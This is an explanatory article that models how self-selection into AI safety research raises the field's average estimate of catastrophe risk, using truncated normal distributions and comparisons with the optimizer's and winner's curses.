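# How self-selection skews the average belief of AI risk experts: the statistical models

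## Why a field's average can be wrong when its members reason well

Self-selection occurs when people decide whether to join a group based partly on the trait that an observer later wants to measure in it. This can happen in research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The field exists to prevent an AI catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, such as humanity losing control of its future to AI systems. Many of its members have estimated the probability of such a catastrophe. People who think it likely have a stronger reason to join the field than people who think it unlikely, so the average estimate inside the field can be higher than the average among everyone who might have joined, even if they all weighed the evidence carefully.

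People arrive at these probabilities in different ways. Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) splits the risk into six premises, gives each a rough probability, and arrives at about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070. In the later version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the first premise is that building the relevant systems will become possible and affordable by that year. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to above 10%. Other safety researchers, machine-learning researchers who answer surveys, and forecasters often give a number without such a calculation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, regard all of these figures as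 guesses. Insurers can count past accidents, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large one, but nobody has past cases or a trusted theory for extinction by AI.

Readers still want a number because it affects what society should prioritise. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would be high enough to make the issue a top priority. Most readers cannot check the arguments, so they turn to the people who have studied the matter longest and take the middle of their estimates. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, appealed to specialist opinion in the discussion under Carlsmith's draft. He estimated that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, put the risk above 10%, whereas the careers adviser 80,000 Hours had told its readers that it lay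 between 1% and 10%. In a typical technical field, Bensinger wrote, it would be "crazy" to contradict the specialists in a career summary without flagging it. His 80% rested on private correspondence, and Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, offered to bet against it. But most people defer to specialists in the same way in medicine or engineering, without hesitation.

### Six people and one job

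Suppose that the right answer is 10%, and that six people study the question separately. Ada arrives at 4%, Boris at 6%, Chen at 8%, Dina at 12%, Emeka at 14% and Freya at 16%. Each is wrong by two to six percentage points, but the errors add up to zero, so the average is exactly 10%.

Then an institute for preventing AI catastrophe starts hiring, and each of the six applies only if they think the risk is above 10%. Dina, Emeka and Freya join, and their average is 14%. Ada, Boris and Chen go into tax law or cancer research, so their estimates don't count toward the field's average. No one has changed an estimate, lied or misread a paper, but the field's average is now four points too high. A larger field would not help. If six thousand people held estimates in the same proportions, three thousand would join and their average would still be 14%.

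An estimate is unbiased here if the method used to reach it is as likely to give too high a figure as too low a one. All six estimates meet that standard. Freya's figure is six points too high by chance, and a critic who went through her reasoning would find no slant in it. The distortion comes from who gets counted. A reader who picks one of the six at random has an even chance of hearing an overestimate, but a reader who picks a member of the institute is certain to hear one. The hiring would have made no difference if the reader had kept asking all six. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, makes a related point in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, which says that sorting people into groups by their optimism introduces no bias in itself, but bias arises when the groups make different numbers of predictions.

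The people who stayed out average 6%, so they are as wrong as the institute, in the other direction. The errors are equal only because the two groups are the same size. AI Impacts observes that the people outside a specialism usually far outnumber those inside it, so the specialists' average is more biased than the outsiders'. If Dina, Emeka and Freya had come from a group of 300 whose average was 10%, the remaining 297 would still average 9.96%.

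In motivated reasoning, by contrast, a person shifts her estimate towards a conclusion that suits her, for instance because her salary depends on it. Group pressure affects people after they join a field, as in the "echo chamber" that Narayanan and Kapoor describe among safety researchers, whereas self-selection happens before they join.

### Measuring errors in small probabilities

In the six estimates above, a right answer of 10% left room for errors in both directions. If the right answer were 2%, an error of six points downwards would put Ada at minus 4%, which is impossible. Estimates of small probabilities also tend to be off by a factor rather than by a fixed number of points. Two people who say 0.1% and 1% disagree far more than two who say 50% and 51%, even though the gap in percentage points is slightly smaller.

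Statisticians therefore often work in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.20 and 2% has −3.89. The scale has no limit in either direction, so no error can push an estimate below 0% or above 100%. Adding 0.69 always doubles the odds. Log-odds also make Carlsmith's range less lopsided. His central estimate is 5%, and his range runs from 0.1% to 40%. The low end is 4.9 percentage points from the centre and the high end is 35 points away, about seven times as far. In log-odds the distances are 4.0 and 2.5, which are still uneven, but a symmetrical curve is no longer an absurd description of the range.

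Two numbers describe such a curve. The mean is the ordinary average. The standard deviation measures spread and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For Ada and the other five, it is about 4.3 percentage points. The normal curve is bell-shaped, with about 68% of values within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. It tends to arise when many small independent influences add up, which is a fair first guess about how people come to differ over a hard question. But it is still an assumption, and it matters most at the edges of the curve, where a field that attracts the most worried people finds its recruits.

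With these pieces the estimate of any one person, written in log-odds, is a sum:

estimate = true risk + shared error + private error

The true risk is the probability that a well-informed, error-free assessor would give on the evidence now available. It is a modelling device, used only to define what "too high" means. Nobody observes it, and even the eventual outcome would not reveal it, since a risk of 2% is compatible with a catastrophe either happening or not.

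Private error is the part of a person's error that is independent of other people's. It may come from her temperament or the order in which she met the arguments. AI Impacts uses a similar model, in which experts' views on when AI will arrive depend on what they know and on somewhat independent factors such as general optimism. There is some evidence that temperament affects forecasts of risk too. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. A gloomy disposition would produce that pattern, but so would belonging to a community that worries about all three, in which case part of the error would not be private.

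Shared error is the error that everyone's estimates have in common. If the whole population has read the same flawed argument, everyone's estimate moves by the same amount. Copying has a similar effect. A contributor to the online *Forecasting Thread: Existential Risk* warned that he had drawn on existing forecasts, so anyone who treated his figure as independent of them would count some evidence twice.

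Averaging shrinks private errors because they tend to cancel. Suppose that private errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. The average of 100 people picked at random has a typical error of 1.5 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.15. If the true risk is 2%, an error of that size moves the estimate to 1.7% or 2.3%. Averaging does not reduce shared error, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that pooling forecasts of AI catastrophe improves them. Self-selection removes people whose private errors lower their estimates, so the private errors that remain no longer cancel.

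### Early statements of the worry about AI

The argument was first made about predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as broadly capable as a human being. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* argues that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it directly, so AGI researchers will be more optimistic than other AI researchers "even if they are all reasonable and equally well informed". AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* makes the same argument about forecasters who are "unbiased but noisy", as the six people above are assumed to be.

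AI Impacts also had data suggesting that in 2015 AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did. The apparent gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and sixty or more between the least optimistic. AI Impacts treated such gaps as a rough upper limit on the selection bias, which came to about two decades between AGI researchers and AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everybody else. The limit holds only if nothing else brings the groups' forecasts closer together. AI Impacts saw few reasons to expect that, but acknowledged that expertise could move forecasts in either direction. If specialist knowledge made AGI researchers expect later dates, the selection bias would have to be larger than the observed gap.

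A similar filter affects whose predictions are recorded. AI Impacts (2015) imagined ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 mention it, so anyone who collects predictions from the books finds only early dates. Surveys have the same problem. The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, who ignored an invitation to one, speculated in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract people keen to have their voices heard.

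On 30 April 2021, Max Daniel, who had helped to run the Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to Bensinger and applied the argument about dates to the likelihood of catastrophe. He wrote that one can think a catastrophe less likely than safety researchers do without calling the field crazy. People are more likely to work on AI safety if they consider a catastrophe likely, so a reader who takes their beliefs as evidence has to correct for that. He added that even the direction of the correction was not fully clear, since early entrants might be better at foreseeing problems. Within the hour, Carlsmith mentioned "strong selection effects" while explaining why he did not put safety researchers on a par with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A month later, another commenter, Ryan Carey, called the more worried camp self-selected and pointed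 out that the less worried camp had a motive to give low figures, which protect the credibility of a person or an institution.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect self-selection outside the safety field too. They argue that a main reason people become AI researchers is the belief that AI can change the world, and that forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. They say this does not make individual forecasters biased.

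Bensinger liked Daniel's correction, but four weeks later he put a limit on it. If the credible range were 1% to 10% and 80% of the field gave estimates above 10%, many of them far above, he would conclude that something was seriously wrong with the field. That inference assumes that selection among careful people produces only modest gaps, which arithmetic can test.

### A running example

Suppose the true risk is 2% and many people estimate it separately, with no shared error. Their errors in log-odds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by about 4.5. Roughly two thirds of the estimates then fall between 0.45% and 8.4%, and about 95% fall between 0.1% and 29%. A person enters the field if her estimate is above an entry threshold of 10%, which is about 1.7 above the true risk in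 log-odds.

Everyone who enters such a field overestimates the risk at least fivefold, although the population as a whole has no bias in either direction. The entrants' average overestimate depends on how estimates are distributed above the threshold, which statisticians summarise with the inverse Mills ratio.

The 2% and the sharp threshold are both arbitrary, but the spread can be compared with real forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 in the 2022 tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%. If the log-odds are normally distributed, that range implies a standard deviation of about 3.0, twice the example's 1.5. Among the superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions, the median was 0.38% and the upper quartile 1%, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. Neither group is a random sample of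 everyone who might have gone into AI safety, and both had spent months trying to persuade each other. FRI reports that few of them changed their minds, so the discussion probably did little to narrow the spread. On this evidence 1.5 is moderate, and a wider spread would increase the selection bias.

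## Entry above a threshold: how large the bias is

To find how far the entrants' average in the running example lies from the truth, let θ (theta) be the true risk in log-odds, σ (sigma) the standard deviation of private errors, and *c* the entry threshold. With no shared error, a person's estimate is

estimate = θ + σ*Z*

where *Z* is a standard normal variable, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She enters if her estimate exceeds *c*. Subtracting θ from both sides and dividing by σ turns this condition into *Z* > α, where

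α = (*c* − θ) / σ

So α (alpha) is the height of the threshold above the truth, counted in standard deviations of private error.

Write φ(*z*) for the height of the normal curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) for the share of the curve that lies below *z*. The share of people who enter is then 1 − Φ(α). To find the average *Z* among them, multiply each value above α by the height of the curve there, add up the products and divide by the share who enter. The sum is easy to find because the slope of the normal curve at *z* is −*z*φ(*z*), which means that the products from α upwards add up to exactly φ(α). The average is therefore

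λ(α) = φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α))

which is the inverse Mills ratio. Converted back to log-odds, the result is

entrants' average = θ + σλ(α)

and the selection bias is σλ(α). Statisticians call the distribution of the entrants' estimates a truncated normal distribution, meaning a bell curve without the part below *c*. Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, apply the same reasoning to people who start a business when they rate their own skill highly enough.

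### The running example solved

A risk of 2% is −3.892 in log-odds, and a threshold of 10% is −2.197. Dividing the gap of 1.695 by 1.5 gives an α of 1.13. At α, the standard normal curve has a height of 0.211 and 12.9% of its area lies to the right, so λ is 0.211 divided by 0.129, or about 1.63. The selection bias is 1.5 times λ, or about 2.45. Adding it to −3.892 gives −1.447, which is a probability of 19%.

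Of 1,000 people, 129 enter, and their average estimate is more than nine times the true risk. Their median estimate is slightly lower, at about 17%, and a quarter of them put the risk at roughly 25% or higher.

This weakens Bensinger's inference that a field whose estimates are mostly above a credible range of 1% to 10% must have gone seriously wrong. In the example, the truth lies inside that range, yet every member's estimate is above it, many of them far above. His inference would be safer if private errors were small. With a σ of 0.5, the entrants' estimates would average 11%, and hardly any would be far above the threshold.

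### The people who stay out

The average belief of those who stay out is θ − σφ(α)/Φ(α). In the example, this is 0.36 below the truth in log-odds, which puts the average at 1.4% when converted to a probability. A survey of only the 871 people outside the field would therefore give an estimate that is too low, but much closer to the truth than the field's 19%.

The population as a whole has no bias, so the entrants' bias multiplied by their number equals the outsiders' bias multiplied by theirs. The entrants' bias therefore accounts for a fraction of the gap between the groups equal to the share of people who stayed out, here 87%. AI Impacts' remark that most of the bias falls on the smaller group holds exactly in this model, whatever the values of σ and *c*.

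The outsiders' greater accuracy helps a reader only if the outsiders publish. AI Impacts collected predictions about human-level AI and counted 41 statements made since 2000, 29 of them by people working on AI or AGI. If members made the same share of the published estimates in the running example, averaging all the published estimates in log-odds would give about 9%, even though members are only 13% of the population.

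### What makes the bias larger or smaller

The table changes one quantity of the running example at a time. All averages are averages of log-odds, converted back to probabilities.

| Case | True risk | σ | Entry threshold | α | Share entering | Entrants' average | Average of those who stay out | Standard deviation among entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2% | 1.5 | 10% | 1.13 | 13% | 19% | 1.4% | 0.64 |
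| Smaller errors | 2% | 1.0 | 10% | 1.69 | 4.5% | 14% | 1.8% | 0.37 |
| Larger errors | 2% | 2.0 | 10% | 0.85 | 20% | 25% | 1.0% | 0.93 |
| Very large errors | 2% | 3.0 | 10% | 0.56 | 29% | 42% | 0.49% | 1.52 |
| Very low threshold | 2% | 1.5 | 0.1% | −2.01 | 98% | 2.2% | 0.06% | 1.41 |
| Low threshold | 2% | 1.5 | 1% | −0.47 | 68% | 4.3% | 0.38% | 1.04 |
| High threshold | 2% | 1.5 | 50% | 2.59 | 0.47% | 62% | 2.0% | 0.44 |
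| Very low true risk | 0.1% | 1.5 | 10% | 3.14 | 0.08% | 14% | 0.10% | 0.39 |
| Low true risk | 0.5% | 1.5 | 10% | 2.06 | 2.0% | 16% | 0.47% | 0.50 |
| Higher true risk | 5% | 1.5 | 10% | 0.50 | 31% | 23% | 2.4% | 0.78 |
| True risk at the threshold | 10% | 1.5 | 10% | 0 | 50% | 27% | 3.2% | 0.90 |

Larger errors have two opposite effects on the bias. They put the threshold fewer standard deviations from the truth, so the entrants are a less extreme part of the population and λ falls. But each standard deviation also spans more log-odds, which raises the bias, and this effect is always stronger. When σ rises from 1 to 2, λ falls from 2.1 to 1.4, but the bias rises from 2.1 to 2.8.

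If the threshold lies above the truth, the bias remains even when errors are small, because everyone who enters must still hold a belief above the threshold. Smaller errors mean that fewer people enter. With a σ of 0.5, only about one person in 2,850 would enter.

A higher threshold raises the bias because it admits only people with larger errors. When the threshold is far above the truth, λ is only slightly larger than α, so most entrants sit just above the threshold and the field's average reflects *c* more than θ. With a threshold of 0.1%, 98% of people qualify, and excluding the most sceptical 2% raises the average only from 2% to 2.2%. This low-threshold case deserves some weight because a person who thinks extinction incomparably worse than any other harm may regard a risk of one in a thousand as reason enough to work on it. A field of such people would have almost no selection bias.

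The last four rows show the biggest problem for anyone who wants to learn the true risk from the field. As the true risk rises a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, the entrants' average less than doubles, from 14% to 27%. The share who enter changes far more, from fewer than one person in a thousand to half the population.

### Why the members agree with each other

Selection also narrows the spread of estimates. Among people above the cut-off the average of *Z*² is 1 + αλ, and subtracting the square of the average gives the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

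variance among entrants = σ²(1 + αλ − λ²)

In the running example the bracket is 0.185, so the standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 0.64. The middle half of the whole population gives estimates between 0.74% and 5.3%, a sevenfold range, while the middle half of the members gives estimates between 12.5% and 25%, a twofold range. If a pollster surveyed 100 members and calculated a 95% confidence interval in the usual way, she would get roughly 17% to 21%. This interval is narrow because the members' estimates are similar, but it is far above the population median of 2%.

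The same bracket measures how strongly the entrants' average responds to the truth. If the true log-odds rose by a small amount, the average would rise by only 0.185 times that amount. So the more selection has narrowed a field, the less we can learn about θ from its average.

Some survey figures fit this pattern. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) asked people invited to a summit on existential risk for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%. In log-odds, this implies a standard deviation of about 1.35, less than half the 3.0 implied by the AI experts' answers in the 2022 tournament. If the wider population had a standard deviation of 3.0, the model would predict about 1.5 among those above an entry threshold of 10%.

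The comparison is rough, since the tournament asked only about extinction and the summit drew its guests from a different population than the tournament's AI experts. The guests may also have agreed with each other for other reasons. One commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and then recommended memos to them before the poll. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

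The leaders also agree on dates. Half of them gave a date between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AGI, whereas in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Part of the difference comes from the question, because the survey asked about automating everything and the leaders' definition of AGI required automating only 90% of roles. Selection on dates is still plausible, because people who don't expect AGI until the next century have less reason to work on its dangers now.

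### Recovering the true risk from the share who enter

Since the share who enter responds so strongly to the truth, an observer can run the model backwards. Let *q* be that share. In a normal population *q* fixes α, the point with a fraction *q* of the curve beyond it, and the definition of α then gives

θ = *c* − σα

In the running example, suppose an observer learns that 12.9% of people entered. She looks up the matching α, which is 1.13, multiplies it by 1.5 and subtracts the result from −2.197. She gets log-odds of −3.892, or a probability of 2%, without asking anyone for an estimate.

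Members' estimates alone would not have been enough, because versions of the model with different true risks can produce nearly the same field. If the true risk is 2% and σ is 2.5, a threshold of 10% produces a field whose lower quartile, median and upper quartile are 16%, 27% and 49%. If the true risk is 10% and σ is 1.8, the same threshold produces 16%, 27% and 47%. A survey of ordinary size could not distinguish these fields, and both are close to the safety leaders' quartiles of 14%, 25% and 50%. But a quarter of the population enters the field in the first case and half in the second.

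The observer also has to know σ to use this method. If she used 1.0 instead of 1.5 in the running example, she would recover a risk of 3.5%, and with 2.0 she would get 1.1%. If she also knows the members' average, she can check her choice, because the average exceeds the threshold by σ(λ − α). In the example, this difference is 0.75 and the share entering gives λ − α = 0.50, so σ must be 1.5. Even with the right σ, she recovers the centre of the population's estimates, which equals the true risk only if there is no shared error.

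### If errors have fat tails

A distribution has fat tails if extreme values are more common than under a normal curve with the same standard deviation. Two standard alternatives to the normal curve show how much fat tails raise the entrants' average.

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially. Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom has even heavier tails. If both keep a standard deviation of 1.5 and the rest of the running example stays the same, the entrants average 24% under the Laplace distribution and 27% under Student's *t*, compared with 19% under the normal. Fewer people enter, about 10% under the Laplace and 7% under Student's *t*, but more of them have very large errors.

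The choice of distribution has a larger effect on how the entrants' average responds to the true risk. Suppose the true risk is 0.1% instead of 2%. Under the normal curve, the entrants' average falls from 19% to 14%. Under the Laplace distribution, it stays at 24%, because an exponential tail has the same shape wherever one cuts it. The entrants' estimates would then contain no information about the true risk as long as it lay below the threshold. Under Student's *t*, the average rises to 57% even though the true risk is lower, because the few people whose estimates still exceed the threshold are mostly those with extreme errors.

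Real forecasts depart from the normal curve, but much of the departure is at the low end. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reported percentiles for the AI extinction forecasts of all the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, leaving out seven people who had answered exactly zero. The 5th percentile was below one in a million and the 95th was 37%. A normal curve with those percentiles would need a σ of at least 4 and a centre below 0.1%, which is lower than even the sceptical superforecasters' median. The lower tail must therefore be much longer than the upper one. People in the lower tail would never enter at a threshold of 10%, so its length doesn't affect the entrants' average. Including that tail in σ would exaggerate the selection bias, so analysts should estimate σ from the upper half of the distribution instead.

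### If people have different thresholds

A single threshold of 10% clearly does not describe the field. The lowest answer among the safety leaders was 5%. An organiser of a parallel survey reported its results in the discussion under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger's 2021 survey of 44 researchers. The parallel survey's 75 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, so at least half were at or below the threshold. Bensinger pointed out that the parallel survey had offered fourteen possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal, but that seems unlikely to explain all of them.

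Suppose instead that thresholds vary from person to person, normally distributed in log-odds around 10% with a standard deviation τ (tau), and unrelated to people's errors. Someone enters if her estimate exceeds her own threshold. The difference between the two has a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), and the selection bias becomes

σ² / √(σ² + τ²) × λ(α′), where α′ = (*c* − θ) / √(σ² + τ²)

If thresholds vary as much as estimates do, so that τ is also 1.5, then 21% of people enter and their average estimate is 8%, which is still four times the truth. The bias falls from 2.45 to 1.45 because many members now join with a low threshold and need not have high estimates. Their thresholds may be low because the pay or the work suits them. About six in ten members would have estimates below 10%, which is closer to the parallel survey than the result with a sharp threshold.

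Thresholds may also differ between employers. In Bensinger's survey, respondents from his own institute, MIRI, put the risk from AI systems that do not do what the people deploying them intended at 80% on average, while those from OpenAI put it at about 21%. This is limited evidence of different thresholds, because only five respondents gave MIRI as their employer and colleagues influence each other after they join. But if an organisation appeals mainly to people who already think catastrophe more likely than not, the table's 50% threshold row is a better guide to its average than the running example. A survey's result will then depend on how many of its respondents work there. MIRI supplied 19% of the respondents who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 2% in the parallel one.

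### Who could have entered

The share who enter is the number of people in the field divided by the number who could have joined, and the second number is much harder to find. For a field of 1,000 people, with the σ and threshold of the running example, the recovered risk is 2% if about 7,700 people could have joined, 0.34% if 100,000 could have, and 0.11% if a million could have. A census of the field would not narrow that range, because it would count only the people who joined.

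The larger denominators are probably wrong because most of the people in them have never considered how likely an AI catastrophe is, so a low estimate can't be what kept them out of the field. The model applies only to people who formed an estimate and could have joined the field. This excludes programmers who never considered the question and worried applicants who weren't hired.

Some people are hard to classify as having entered the field or stayed out. Commenting on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal noted that people who worry about present-day AI but do not expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend a summit like the one surveyed. Many of them have thought about catastrophic risk and found it too remote to work on. Counting them among the people who stayed out lowers the share who entered, and therefore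 lowers the risk an observer infers from that share.

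## How this differs from the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse

Decision analysts and economists described similar overestimates before anyone applied the argument to AI. Two of these, the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse, are so similar to the threshold model that it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another. All three have the same cause, but they differ in what makes the overestimate grow and in how much we can still learn about the truth from the selected estimates.

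### One assessor, many options

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers an analyst who estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased on its own. But an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if the analyst has overestimated it, so the recommended option tends to be worse than she expects.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the top estimate is, on average, at least as high as the chosen option's true value. The top estimate minus the chosen option's true value is at least the top estimate minus the best option's true value, because no option is truly better than the best one. The second difference is at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate, because no estimate is higher than the top one. This error averages zero, so the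 first difference averages zero or more.

If three options are equally good and the errors are normal and independent, the analyst overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 standard deviations on average. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser 2011) gives 1.54 for ten options and about 2 for thirty. The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. If the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.54. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for that case, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly as the true values spread apart than the original figures suggested.

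### One object, many assessors

In an auction, many bidders value a single object and the highest bid wins. Suppose a drilling licence is worth $10 million to whoever holds it, and ten companies estimate its value with errors that have a standard deviation of $3 million. The highest of the ten estimates averages $14.6 million. If every company bids its estimate, the winner loses $4.6 million on average. This is the winner's curse, which Capen, Clapp and Campbell described in a petroleum journal in 1971. Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their estimates, and they bid even less when they have more rivals.

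The winner's curse has the same arithmetic as the optimizer's curse, since both depend on the highest of several noisy numbers. In the threshold model, as in the winner's curse, many people assess the same thing, but the model counts everyone above the threshold instead of only the highest. The table applies all three to the running example's errors. Its first row assumes that all the threats are equally likely.

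| Whose estimate counts | Average overestimate in log-odds | Average estimate if the true risk is 2% | The same with ten times as many threats or people | Average estimate if the true risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor's estimate of the threat she ranks highest out of ten | 2.31 | 17% | 47% | 1.0% |
| The most worried of ten assessors of one threat | 2.31 | 17% | 47% | 1.0% |
| Everyone above an entry threshold of 10% | 2.45 | 19% | 19% | 14% |

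The three average overestimates in log-odds are similar only because the examples use ten threats or ten people. Ranking more threats or asking more people raises the highest estimate, in log-odds, without limit. Among 1,000 people, the most worried would on average put a 2% risk at about 73%, so a journalist who looks for the most alarming expert adds the winner's curse to any selection into the field. In the threshold model, a larger population produces a larger field with the same average belief.

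The last column matters more to a reader who wants to learn the true risk. In log-odds, the highest of ten estimates changes one for one with the true risk, so a reader who knows the number of assessors and the size of their errors can subtract 2.31 and be right on average. No fixed subtraction works for a field made up only of people whose estimates are above a threshold, because their average hardly changes when the true risk changes.

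### Regression to the mean

In each row, the selected estimates are high partly because their errors are positive. If a new assessor with an independent error estimated the same risk, her estimate would not have been selected in this way. Averaged in log-odds, such second estimates would equal the true risk, which is 2% in all three rows.

The second estimate falls all the way back here because everything in a row has the same true risk. If the threats differ in risk, a high estimate is partly a sign of a high risk, and the second estimate falls only part of the way. The estimate also falls only if it contains a new error. A member who repeats her old reasoning will repeat her old answer, which is one reason why estimates need not fall after people enter a field.

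### Choosing the option one overestimates

People who choose a career are more like Smith and Winkler's analyst than like bidders, since each of them compares several options. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that choosing among options is enough to make rational people overoptimistic if they have different priors, meaning different beliefs before they see any evidence. Someone who picks the action she thinks most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them. In the same model, people also tend to credit success to their own choice and blame failure on circumstances, and too many of them expect to outperform others.

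The mechanism would affect every field of catastrophe research at once. Suppose that ten threats each have a true risk of 2%, that everyone estimates all ten with independent errors of the usual size, and that each person works on the threat she rates highest. A tenth of the people join each field. On average, the members of each field then put their own threat at 17% and each of the other nine at about 1.6%. The result for each field is close to that of the running example, even though nobody here applies a threshold of 10%.

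Researchers could look for this pattern by surveying each field about the other fields' threats. The gloomy temperament that may have linked people's forecasts in the 2022 tournament would complicate the results. If it raises all ten of a person's estimates equally, it doesn't change which threat she ranks first, but it could still determine whether she works on any of them.

People could in principle allow for this. In an example from Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, a manager who launches the product with the best sales forecast could expect to sell less than forecast. Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova ran four studies in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* to test whether people do this. Participants estimated house prices, job candidates' scores or amounts of money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*. Both students and managers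 were too optimistic about the options they chose, as if they did not know that choosing favours overestimated options. The effect was stronger when there were many options, when people were more uncertain about them and when the true values were close together, as Smith and Winkler's arithmetic predicts.

Unlike motivated reasoning, this explanation doesn't require anyone to defend a choice after making it. Other mechanisms can add to it, such as overconfidence that arises while deciding, the subject of *When deciding creates overconfidence* (2025). House prices are far easier to estimate than the risk of extinction. A buyer can look up what similar houses sold for and learn how wrong her guesses tend to be, but nobody gets that feedback about AI catastrophe. People probably don't correct better for errors they can't measure, though these studies did not test that.

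### A ranking of threats to humanity

The blogger titotal has applied the optimizer's curse to existential risk by simulating an assessor who ranks 100 threats. The true probabilities of extinction follow a power law in which the number of threats above a given probability falls tenfold whenever that probability rises tenfold. The smallest probability is one in ten million. The assessor's estimate of each threat is its true probability multiplied by a random factor. The logarithm of this factor has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth.

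Over several thousand repetitions, the assessor overestimated the probability of the top-ranked threat by a median factor of about 60,000. In one run she put it at 6.64%, when the true probability was 0.00002%.

A formula shows where this huge factor comes from. Measure everything in orders of magnitude, and let σ be the standard deviation of the errors and *s* that of the true risks. If both follow normal curves, the average overestimate of the top threat is

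*m*σ² / √(*s*² + σ²)

where *m* is the average highest value among as many standard normal draws as there are threats, about 2.51 for a hundred. The power law in titotal's simulation gives an *s* of only 0.43. With that value, the formula gives a factor of about 80,000 for 100 threats and 1,000 for ten, close to the simulated 60,000 and 1,000, so it is accurate enough to test the assumptions.

| Case, with 100 threats | σ | *s* | Typical overestimate of the top threat |
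|---|---|---|---|
| titotal's assumptions | 2 | 0.43 | 80,000 times |
| True risks spread as widely as errors | 2 | 2 | 3,500 times |
| Half the error variance common to all threats | 2 | 0.43 | 2,500 times |
| Errors as large as the spread among AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 1.3 | 0.43 | 1,300 times |
| Errors of one order of magnitude | 1 | 0.43 | 200 times |
| Errors of the running example | 0.65 | 0.43 | 23 times |
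| Running example's errors, half their variance common, true risks widely spread | 0.65 | 2 | 1.8 times |

Error size matters most, because the overestimate in orders of magnitude grows almost in proportion to σ when errors are much larger than the differences between threats. titotal's rule of thumb is that each additional order of magnitude of error increases the overestimate a hundredfold. The default error of two orders of magnitude came from the spread of expert forecasts, and titotal notes that the true errors could be larger than that spread. They could also be smaller than the default, since the tournament's AI experts had an implied spread of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

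The assumed distribution of true risks is harder to defend. Under this power law, nine in ten threats have a true probability below one in a million, and the chance that any of the hundred reaches 1% is only about one in a thousand. So the simulation comes close to assuming that every estimate of 1% or more is a mistake. titotal justifies the power law by its fit to the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks, but concedes that those patterns hold within one kind of danger, whereas the simulation compares different kinds. Nobody can settle the matter from a list of estimates, because the list shows only the combined spread of true risks and errors, and the size of the curse depends on how much of that spread is error.

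The simulation also treats the errors as independent across threats. An assessor who is ten times too pessimistic about everything will overestimate every threat but still rank them in the same order, so only errors specific to each threat contribute to the curse. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same fixed amount. The higher estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but 50% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the curse disappears. titotal concedes that correlated errors would probably make the overestimate smaller.

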